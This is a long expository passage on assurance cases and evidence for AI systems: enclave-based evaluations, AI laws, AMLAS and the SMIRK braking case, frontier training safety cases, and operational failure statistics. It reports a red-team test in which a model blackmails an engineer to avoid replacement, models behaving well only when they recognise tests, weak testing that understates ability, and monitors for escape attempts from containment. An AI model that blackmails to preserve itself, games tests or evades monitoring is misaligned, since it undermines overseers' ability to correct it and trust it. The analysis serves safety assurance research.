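In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the first trials in which both sides had real secrets to protect (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from the AILuminate benchmark's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own prompts. An earlier trial in 2024, by Anthropic and the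 UK's institute, protected no secrets because it used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

Repeating a test can't expose leaked questions, a wrong answer key or a model that recognises it is being tested. Running the test in an enclave gives useful evidence that the questions haven't leaked, because the developer never receives them, but it doesn't help with the other two problems.

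The parties still have to trust someone. Trask and colleagues accept that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer could defeat the protection by working together. The 2026 trial required more trust. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have been too much work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system to check its hash, because the build uses private signing keys. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and, because its services signed and verified the attestation, helped to confirm that the test was genuine. An assurance case that cited the result would need to include all three facts.

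An attestation can also be valid when the protection has failed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how an attacker could have added fake devices to a protected machine as it started. The machine would have given those devices access to private memory, and the attestation would still have passed every check. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the startup process so that this kind of tampering now alters the hashes. Miller reports that a separate campaign planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Afterwards, OpenRouter, which passes users' prompts to many AI providers, disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs only on protected hardware.

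Estimates of the overhead vary greatly. Trask and colleagues estimate less than 5% extra computing on recent NVIDIA chips with built-in protection. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) used Amazon's enclaves, where its benchmarks cost 2.2 times as much to run as on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as on the graphics chips that usually run AI models. Trask and colleagues think the main obstacle is now the human work of agreeing contracts and reviewing code.

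### Evidence that has to stay secret

People often have good reasons not to show their evidence. The scan-sorting test uses patients' images, the supplier's model is a trade secret, and a transcript in which a chatbot explains how to make a poison is dangerous to publish. A benchmark also loses its value once developers can train on it.

The usual answer is to give different people different levels of access. The ICO suggests a restricted repository for sensitive items, a summary of the assurance case for people affected by a decision, and a fuller version for experts and auditors. The repository can also hold notes on how to interpret each item and how it supports the claims. SACM has fields for a document's security classification and permitted recipients. In the scan-sorting case, patients might see the miss rate and its limits, the hospital might see the full test report, and an auditor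 might see every scan and reading.

Tiered access depends on how well the people in the inner tier do their job, because a patient who reads that an auditor found the evidence sufficient can't judge whether the auditor asked good questions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on investigations at the evaluation organisation METR, argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra's reasons include that publication would let competing companies copy safety methods that work, bring in scientists with no stake in fast development, and expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. Cotra admits that complete openness isn't possible. METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

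Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk about verifying safety cases for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about that risk are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. This is a fair objection to relying heavily on hashes and enclaves. They can prove exactly which model was tested, but that is of little use if nobody can say what result would count against the claim.

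Another approach lets outsiders query data they can't see. In a 2023 project described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), outside researchers used software from the nonprofit OpenMined to study the French video platform Dailymotion this way. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since agreed to work with OpenMined on similar methods for testing AI, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Because researchers can't see the data, however, they may not notice if the company loaded the wrong data or left some out.

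Tang wants the public to be able to replay a developer's safety tests eventually, without forcing the developer to release its model at once. The proposal has three steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash with the name of each version of a model that it puts into service, and runs the model in a way that gives identical outputs for identical inputs.
2. It runs its safety tests in protected hardware, which records the complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
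3. It places a copy of the model in escrow, to be released on terms fixed in advance, such as when public models already exceed it on every risk that the developer tracks. Anyone can then check the hash and rerun the tests.

Before the release, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The proof could show that the model with the published hash produced a given output, while keeping the weights secret.

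The first step alone would fill a gap by letting users check that the model they have is the one in the safety report. The third would come too late, perhaps by years, to inform the decision whether to release the model. It could still improve the original evidence, since a developer that expects outsiders to replay its tests has a strong reason not to falsify them. Tang does not specify who would hold the model in escrow or who would decide that the conditions had been met. A successful replay would also show only that the published transcripts are genuine, and the developer might have run other tests without publishing them.

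### What the law requires

Developers must keep some records whether or not they write an assurance case. The main duties in the EU, California and New York apply to different companies.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main records | Deadline for reporting incidents | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, or in regulated products | Technical documentation and automatic logs | 15 days for most serious incidents, less for the gravest | 2 December 2027 or August 2028 |
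| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep the documentation up to date. The documentation must cover the system's design, data and testing, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep it for ten years so that the authorities can inspect it. The system must also log events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system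 must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Separate documentation duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring and credit scoring. AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover has until August 2028, and a medical tool like the scan sorter would probably fall into this group. The European Parliament also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, according to its timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic, because they gain time without fixing the excessive demands on high-risk systems.

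California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. New York's law is similar, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check that evidence.

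The EU records would be the most useful in an assurance case. A signed and dated test report that identifies the system is direct evidence for a measured claim, such as 6 misses in 600, although the provider usually ran the test itself. The case would still need to argue that the result applies to a particular hospital. The minimum period for keeping logs is too short for some purposes. If a patient's lawyer asks about a missed scan after a year, the hospital may have lawfully deleted the tool's output, so the hospital should choose a longer period based on the claims it needs to support.

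The documents that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish are weaker evidence of safety. A framework shows what a developer promised to do, and a summary of a risk assessment is a derived source, whose originals may stay inside the company. The penalties for false statements give readers some reason to believe the facts in these documents, but they help little with vague claims.

Incident reports are valuable because a developer must file them even when they count against its safety case. But most go to state officials, so an outside reviewer may not see them. A developer that has filed none may have had no incidents, or may have failed to notice them.

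## Evidence recorded while an AI system is built

Developers record two kinds of evidence while they build a system. *Process evidence* shows how people did the work, such as a training log or the minutes of a design review. *Product evidence* shows what the resulting system does, such as a record that the scan-sorting tool missed 6 of 600 urgent scans. Engineers disagree about how strongly evidence of good work supports a claim about how a system will behave.

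### Process and product

Feakins and colleagues ask for a history of engineering decisions, which is useful partly because testers can try only a tiny share of the situations a system will meet. Audits done after the work is finished are too late to change it, and *Ethical Assurance* describes datasheets (documents about a dataset) and model cards as "nowhere near enough" unless the team also examines its choices critically throughout the project.

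Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, want a safety case to concern outcomes. A careful team can still build a dangerous system, and this objection to relying on process records is stronger for machine learning. In a worked example in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a team trains many candidate models for the same task. Because training involves chance, every candidate is different, and the team has to test them to find out which meet the safety requirements. The record of the process may be much the same for a good candidate and a bad one, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

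An assurance case that argues from how a system was built to how it behaves needs the premise that systems built that way usually behave well. Aircraft software has a long service record that supports such a premise, but machine learning has no comparable record, and its methods change every few years.

Process evidence is more useful for deciding whether to believe product evidence than for showing that a tool works well. An assessor can't tell from a result of 6 misses in 600 scans whether the supplier trained the tool on the test scans, but can check this in a log of how the supplier divided its data. If the log shows that the training and test data overlap, the test result loses most of its value, however good it was. If the tool missed 60 scans, a perfect log doesn't make that result any better.

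### The stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the original version. The method is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before deployment, such as image classifiers, and it covers only the component, not the larger system that uses it, such as a car or hospital. At each stage, the team produces artefacts and uses them to fill in a template argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

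| Stage | Main artefacts | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component; the component's safety requirements | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment (the main claim, which the later stages support) |
| Requirements | Measurable targets for the model; results of validating them | The targets capture what the safety requirements intended |
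| Data | Data requirements and the reasons for them; three datasets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| Training | The model; a log of development decisions; internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way, and it meets the targets on internal test data |
| Verification | Verification data and the reasons for choosing them; results | The model meets the targets on inputs that its developers did not use |
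| Deployment | A log of assumptions; checks of the hardware and software; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the real system |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs.

To set a requirement for the detector, the team first decides how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. It then estimates how many signs the car will pass and how many video frames will show each one. From these figures, the team requires the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one appears within 80 metres.

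The typical gap is that the number doesn't show how dangerous the errors are. If the team measures the 95% as an average over all frames, the detector could miss every sign in one frame out of 20, which is probably harmless because the other 19 frames remain. It could also miss the same one of 20 signs in every frame, so that sign is never detected. The team then sets the model a target score of at least 0.90, which combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single number can rarely define safety, so the team also has to show that a model with this score would meet each of the original requirements.

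AMLAS assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole system gave the component the right safety requirements. The evidence for this belongs in the whole system's safety case, which may not exist, and that evidence can be hard to produce. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what would count as unsafe treatment when a team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses for patients with sepsis.

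In the example, the team's data consists of pictures from Germany, but the car will drive in the UK, so the team must remove the signs that British roads don't have. The team also has too few pictures of heavy rain, so it adds artificial ones. This helps only if the artificial rain affects the detector as real rain would.

Completeness is the hardest of the four properties to achieve. The team lists six features that could affect the detector: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and how badly the sign is damaged. Three of these have four levels and three have three levels, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for every type of sign. Some combinations can't occur, but the team would still struggle to photograph the rest. The list also includes only the features that somebody thought of.

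The development log records each training decision and the reason for it, such as starting from a model built for a self-driving truck. This shows that the team had reasons, but not that they were good ones. Choosing the candidate with the best internal test score also makes that score overstate its performance. Suppose the supplier of the scan-sorting tool trained 20 candidates, all with a true miss rate of 2%, and tested each on 600 urgent scans. Each candidate would have a 4% chance of missing 6 or fewer. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 did so would be about 60%. Candidates trained on the same data tend to make similar errors, which lowers this figure, but the chosen candidate's score would still overstate its performance.

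**Verification.** The developers must not use the verification data until they consider a model fit for release, and the people who collect the data should work independently of the developers. Paterson and colleagues want the data to contain more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. Testing on such data exposes more faults, but the resulting failure rate is not an estimate of the failure rate on the road. A team that wants to claim a rate, as the hospital does with its 2% limit, also needs a representative sample.

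**Deployment.** If the car's computer is too small for the original model, engineers store the model's numbers with less precision. The car then runs a slightly different model from the one the team verified, so the team has to repeat the verification on the car's hardware. Assumptions that nobody wrote down are harder to check. When a team used AMLAS for a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, the team found a hazard during deployment that was missing from the original analysis. The system could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue.

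### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish a whole safety case, so the most instructive example is a research project. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) described a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They built it over two years at a Swedish research institute and several engineering companies. They released the code and the safety case under an open-source licence, along with 185 gigabytes of labelled images. They believed theirs was the first full use of AMLAS by people who had not written it.

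SMIRK is for country roads. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a machine-learning model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the car brakes as hard as it can. The main safety requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It must therefore avoid both missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking", which is braking for something else, such as a traffic cone. The team judged that missing a pedestrian would be more severe, but that the driver could still brake, whereas the driver would have almost no chance to respond to ghost braking.

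The team translated these hazards into numerical requirements for the model, including:

- identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy;
- miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres;
- produce false detections at a rate of no more than 0.1% per image within 80 metres;
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, miss no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image;
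- locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres.

A model that repeatedly failed to detect the same pedestrian could still have a good average score, but it would fail the rule about sequences.

The team tested the model on internal test images and then on verification images that it had kept out of training, before testing the complete system in the simulator. It chose scenarios by working through a grid of settings rather than using a search program to look for collisions. A grid covers the settings evenly and is easy to explain, but it can miss dangerous combinations that lie between its points. Borg and colleagues regarded the grid as a necessary starting point and thought searches could later help find weaknesses.

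Two formal inspections, one of the requirements and one of the data plan, provided process evidence. Reviewers read each document alone for two weeks, met to compare their findings, and later checked the corrections. Readers can trace each correction in the project's public history. The team also used the reviewers' separate findings to estimate how many problems remained unfound, with a method that biologists use to count animals. In its simplest form, if one reviewer finds *a* problems, another finds *b*, and *c* problems are on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *c*. For example, if the reviewers find 20 and 15 problems, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. They have found 25 different problems, so about 5 remain.

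The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and are equally likely to find any problem. Each SMIRK reviewer examined a different aspect, which reduces the overlap between their findings and makes the estimate too high. Problems that no reviewer was equipped to notice would make it too low. All the reviewers came from organisations that took part in the project, so the inspections, though careful, were not independent of it.

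The evidence was strongest for claims about the simulator. Other people can download the model and images and rerun the tests to check whether the model meets the numerical requirements in the simulator. The four-second rule also had a sound basis, because the team checked it against braking distances at different speeds.

The claim that the numbers were safe enough had weaker support. The team adapted its performance requirements from an earlier study of pedestrian crossings and took the 93% from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. It then validated that figure empirically for SMIRK, but in a simulator. The limit on false detections, 0.1% per image, shows why the origin of a number matters. The camera supplies at least ten images a second, so a car approaching a traffic cone for four seconds takes about 40. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false detection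 would be about 4%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the car meets such objects and whether a single false detection can trigger the brakes.

For other claims, the team assumed that the rest of the development met the main car safety standard and that the outside software tools worked properly. It excluded deliberate attacks and didn't examine how SMIRK would interact with other driver-assistance systems. The case had no evidence for its most important assumption, that simulator results would apply to real roads. Borg and colleagues stated that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

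The SMIRK team also found that the simulator was a poor source of negative examples, the images used to teach a model what is not a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects its designers included, and they may leave out things found beside real roads, such as scarecrows. SMIRK has an extra check that rejects images unlike its training data, but the team had to develop this check in the same simulator. The assurance case was therefore weakest on ghost braking, the hazard that drivers can do least about.

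Borg and colleagues concluded that they had enough evidence for the machine-learning component. That conclusion is reasonable if the claim covers only the simulator. Even for this very limited system, the case needed all 34 artefacts in the 2021 version of AMLAS.

### General-purpose models

AMLAS depends on the team knowing what the component is for before training begins. Paterson and colleagues say they are not mainly concerned with large language models. Developers of these models often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training, so they can't list the hazards of those abilities beforehand.

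Developers have responded by linking safeguards to the abilities they find. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it releases a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) also applies to some models that only the company's staff use, because of the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

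These thresholds change what a developer has to prove. The supplier of the scan-sorting tool wants a high score, which is hard to get by accident. A developer trying to show that its model can't help with an attack needs a low score, which it can get by testing badly, for example with clumsy prompts or too little time. The assurance case therefore needs evidence that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability.

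Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, shows what evidence recorded during development can support. In a capability test, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. This is direct evidence that the model helped these people write better plans. It is much weaker evidence that the model would help someone carry out an attack, because an attacker needs more than a good plan. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability and released the model under stricter protections. This was the right response to inconclusive evidence, because the developer has the burden of proof.

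In a red-team exercise from the same report, testers gave the model the role of an assistant at an invented company. It read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said its replacement had the same values. Like any successful attack, one such run refutes a claim that the model never behaves this way. But the testers designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement, so the 84% figure is almost no evidence of how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use.

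Interpretability research looks for the causes of behaviour inside a model. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (September 2025), Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This is evidence that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, which the test scores alone could not establish. It is weaker evidence about how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, because the researchers may not have found all the relevant patterns, and suppressing some of them may have disturbed other parts of the model.

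All three kinds of evidence describe a finished or nearly finished model, so they would come too late if the danger arose during training.

### Before a training run continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers produce safety evidence earlier, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that score well. OpenAI sees full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI had just paused training of its newest model after reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

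The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes what the company wants developers to document:

- *Training data and graders.* People and automated tools review the data, adjust the graders and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Developers also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- *Containment.* Several layers of security surround the isolated environment in which the model works, and red teams keep looking for ways through them.
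- *Monitoring.* A monitor should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types. If staff don't acknowledge an urgent alert by a set deadline, the affected run pauses automatically.
- *Transcripts.* Developers keep tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, in evaluations and in use inside the company.
- *Dissent.* Somebody from another team writes a report that looks for flaws in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.

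The reviews of the data are process evidence and, like other process evidence, can be thorough yet miss what matters. The transcripts are product evidence about a model that is still changing. They could become the most useful of these records, because investigators can search them later for behaviour that nobody was originally looking for. According to 凤凰网, developers should also be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Without that record, a developer could withdraw a faulty model without removing its influence on later models.

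The absence of alerts from a monitor can be evidence that a model has not misbehaved, if the developer knows how often the monitor catches misbehaviour. Suppose it catches 90% of the model's attempts to break out of its isolated environment, and each attempt has the same independent chance of being missed. It would miss both of two attempts only 1% of the time, so the absence of alerts would be strong evidence against repeated attempts. But developers can measure the detection rate only for kinds of misbehaviour they already know about, usually by staging examples, so the absence of alerts provides very little evidence about other kinds.

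The dissent report resembles the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. It may be the best idea in the guidelines, because the training team wants its run to go ahead. The final review is less independent. The reviewers are a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. 凤凰网 also lists research heads and vice-presidents among the leaders who answer for a run and its safety case, so the same person might answer for a run and review it. OpenAI would make safety part of these leaders' performance reviews. It would also give the documents to its internal oversight bodies and give auditors enough access to check them.

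When something serious goes wrong, OpenAI wants investigators to look for the cause by experiment, for example by removing one element of the training at a time. 卜 reports that the company would publish the findings afterwards. Such experiments could show that a particular way of training affects how the model behaves, which process evidence usually cannot show. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them.

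### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof fits the ICO and Turing definition better than any other evidence from development. A program called a proof checker checks every step against fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's discretion. Anyone with the files can repeat the check and get the same result, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). Claude first had to fix bugs in some of the libraries, so the proofs for those libraries apply only to the corrected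 code.

One proof covers a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Tests could never establish this, because even a 32-byte input has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 1 followed by 77 zeros.

But each part of the statement also limits its scope. The proof doesn't cover multithreaded programs, larger inputs, or programs that run without crashing but give the wrong answer. A user also has to trust that the proof checker works and that the mathematical description of the software matches what the computer does. Within those limits, almost no doubt remains about the measured claim, so any remaining doubt about the useful claim is about whether the right property was chosen.

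In the verification stage of AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues require a team that relies on a formal proof to argue also that the property captures the intent of the safety requirement, and that the mathematical model represents both the trained model and its surroundings. In their stop-sign example, a tool called DeepCert can prove that fog below a certain density never changes the detector's answer for any picture in the verification set. The proof covers every density below that level, which no set of test photographs could do. It doesn't cover other pictures, and it represents fog with a mathematical formula that may differ from real fog. Such proofs also require too much computing to work yet for many of the large networks used in industry.

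The supplier of the scan-sorting tool might similarly prove that a slight change in brightness never moves any of the 600 test scans to the other queue, but it could not prove that the tool recognises a collapsed lung, because nobody has defined a collapsed lung as a mathematical property of an image. The supplier still needs radiologists to identify which scans show a collapsed lung, and a test to count how many the tool misses.

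## Evidence recorded while an AI system is in use

An AI system in use has to handle whatever cases arrive, rather than cases chosen by testers. Once the hospital switches on the scan-sorting tool, it can start to collect evidence for Claim 5, that the tool has missed no larger a share of urgent scans since installation than it did in the test. This evidence comes from the patients, machines and staff that the claim is about. But the hospital's ordinary work is not designed as an experiment, so its records include some events and omit others for reasons that may have little to do with safety.

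### How events enter the record

| Record | Who or what decides that an event enters it | Example | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Software, following rules that engineers wrote | The score, queue and time for each scan | Whether the tool was right |
| Monitoring measure | Whoever chose what to count | The share of scans marked urgent each week | Problems that don't change the measure |
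| Complaint | Someone who notices harm, blames the system and takes the trouble to write | A patient who waited nine hours with a collapsed lung | Harm that people don't notice or don't connect with the tool |
| Incident report | Staff or a company, who judge whether the event fits a definition | A nurse's report of the same case | Near misses and events just below the threshold |
| Sampled review | Chance, once somebody has chosen what to sample from | A second reading of random scans from the ordinary queue | Anything outside that group, and most rare events |

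A random sample of scans is the best basis for estimating an error rate, because every scan has a known chance of selection. Complaints and incident reports can disprove a claim that a failure never happens, but a fall in their number may mean either that the tool has improved or that patients have stopped complaining because they no longer expect a reply.

Incident records based on news coverage are especially incomplete. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which contributors compile from media reports, with the collisions that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was only 0.123, and allowing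 for publication delays of up to six months did not produce a significant match. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision to the state in every month.

Compulsory reporting avoids this filter but still depends on definitions. California has also required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, occasions when the automation stops driving and a person takes over. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that the number of disengagements depends partly on the vehicles, routes and testing strategies each company chooses. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads may report fewer than a company with a better system in a city centre. The state does not present the reports as a comparison between companies.

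Incident counts also need a denominator, such as miles driven, because a larger fleet has more chances to crash. In Abraham and colleagues' data, the number of incidents stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024 while self-driving cars covered more miles. Incidents per mile therefore appeared to fall, but the trend was weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

Lin and colleagues advise developers to start with the claim and decide before deployment what they must record to test it, because they may be unable to recover missing information later. If the hospital kept records only of problem cases, it could count misses but would have no total to divide them by. The operator usually has the best data, but it has an interest in the result and may choose the definitions and comparisons. Lin and colleagues would still include operators, because excluding them would make rigorous evaluation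 impossible for many systems. They want operators to disclose their methods and outsiders to repeat the analysis where they can.

### Counting uses without a failure

Suppose a system has worked *n* times without a failure. If its chance of failing in each use is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the bound is therefore about 1 in 1,000. To support a claim of 1 in a million, a developer needs about 3 million uses without a failure. A single failure raises the number of uses needed for the 1 in 1,000 claim from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

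The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- *The chance of failure is the same throughout.* The version, the users and the mix of tasks have to stay the same, both during the run and in the future uses that the claim covers.
- *Uses are independent.* If one customer sends a chatbot 3,000 nearly identical requests, they provide little more evidence than a single request.
- *Somebody would notice every failure.* If people notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and the claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 6,000 uses.
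- *Nobody picked the run because it was clean.* A supplier that starts counting the day after each failure will always have a run without failures.

The third assumption is often false for AI systems. A person who believes a chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine may leave satisfied, and the log will record the conversation as successful.

Very demanding claims would need an impossibly large number of uses to support them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of commercial aircraft in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, where catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. They note that, without other information, *n* hours without a failure justify only about a 50% expectation of another *n* hours without one. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 copies of the system running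 at once.

### Adding confidence from development

Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft, because design work, reviews and proofs already give engineers some confidence that the software has no critical faults. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this confidence with the software's operating record. Bloomfield and Rushby report that if engineers are 95% confident beforehand that there are no such faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10 × *n* hours without one likely.

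The method can be worked through in a simple case. Let *c* be the probability, before the first use, that the system has no critical faults. If it does have faults, nobody knows how often they will cause failures, so let *s* be the chance that a faulty system survives *n* uses. After *n* uses without a failure, the chance of surviving another *k* × *n* is:

(*c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*^(*k* + 1)) ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*)

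The inference is conservative because it uses whichever value of *s* makes the answer smallest. When *c* is 50% and *k* is 1, this value is about 0.41. A system with this value is reliable enough to have had a fair chance of running without failure so far, but unreliable enough that it could well fail during the next *n* uses.

| Confidence before the first use | Chance of another *n* uses without a failure | Chance of another 10 × *n* |
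|---|---|---|
| No information, so every failure rate is equally likely | 50% | 9% |
| 50% that there are no critical faults | At least 82% | At least 59% |
| 95% that there are no critical faults | At least 98% | At least 96% |

In the last row, nearly all the confidence comes from development. A system with a 95% chance of having no critical faults already has at least a 95% chance of never failing, and the operating record raises the chance of no failure in the next 10 × *n* uses by only about one percentage point. If the engineers were overconfident, the calculation won't show this unless a failure occurs. One critical failure would prove that the system had faults, and the engineers would have to start again.

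Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a way to build confidence in stages. On the first day, an airline needs assurance only for the first few months and the first few aircraft. Each period without a failure then supports confidence in a longer period or more aircraft. They estimate that prior confidence and this staged approach together could reduce the testing needed from a billion hours to perhaps 10,000. An AI developer can similarly release a system to a small group first, but early users are often more careful or expert, so their experience may not apply to later users.

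Conservative Bayesian inference needs a prior confidence that the assurance case has to justify with evidence from development. This is hard for machine learning, which lacks the long service record of aircraft software. The scan-sorting tool also can't realistically be fault-free, since everyone expects it to miss some urgent scans. The hospital would instead have to start from a justified probability that the tool's miss rate is below 2%, which is the claim it is trying to establish. The method also doesn't help if nobody notices the failures.

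### Misses that nobody sees

Suppose the tool has sorted 10,000 scans since installation. It marked 800 as urgent, and radiologists judged 300 of these to be urgent. The other 500 were false alarms, but the hospital doesn't know how many urgent scans are among the 9,200 that the tool left in the ordinary queue. Radiologists eventually read those scans, but their routine reports don't state whether a scan met the test's definition of urgent when it arrived. The hospital therefore asks radiologists to re-read 1,000 of the 9,200, chosen at random, and they find no urgent scans.

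This looks reassuring, but the 3/*n* rule shows how little it proves:

1. With no urgent scan among 1,000, the upper bound on the share of urgent scans in the ordinary queue is 3/1,000, or 0.3%.
2. Applied to all 9,200 scans, 0.3% is about 28 urgent scans that the tool may have missed.
3. The total number of urgent scans would then be about 328, the 300 that the tool found and the 28 that it missed.
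4. The miss rate could therefore be as high as 28 in 328, or about 8%.

A more exact calculation, which allows for the radiologists having re-read more than a tenth of the queue, gives about 26 missed scans, still about 8% of urgent scans. The audit measured how many scans in the ordinary queue are urgent, and it is good evidence that very few are. It doesn't support the more useful claim that the tool misses at most 2% of urgent scans, because urgent scans are so rare that even 0.3% of the ordinary queue is a large number compared with the 300 that the tool found.

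The tool is within the limit if it has missed no more than 6 urgent scans. To establish this with 95% confidence, the radiologists would have to re-read about 3,200 scans and find none urgent. Even a good tool would usually fail this audit. If it had missed only 3 urgent scans, a miss rate of 1%, the sample would include at least one of them about 72% of the time.

Pooling audits over a longer period is more practical. After 100,000 scans with the same proportions, the hospital would know of 3,000 urgent scans. If the radiologists had re-read 10,000 from the ordinary queue and found none urgent, the bound would still be about 28 missed scans, but the miss rate would be below 1%. The hospital could also re-read a larger share of the scans that scored just below the urgency threshold, where misses are more likely, and correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates the rate. Pooling is valid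 only if the tool and its use stay much the same.

### Waymo's crash record

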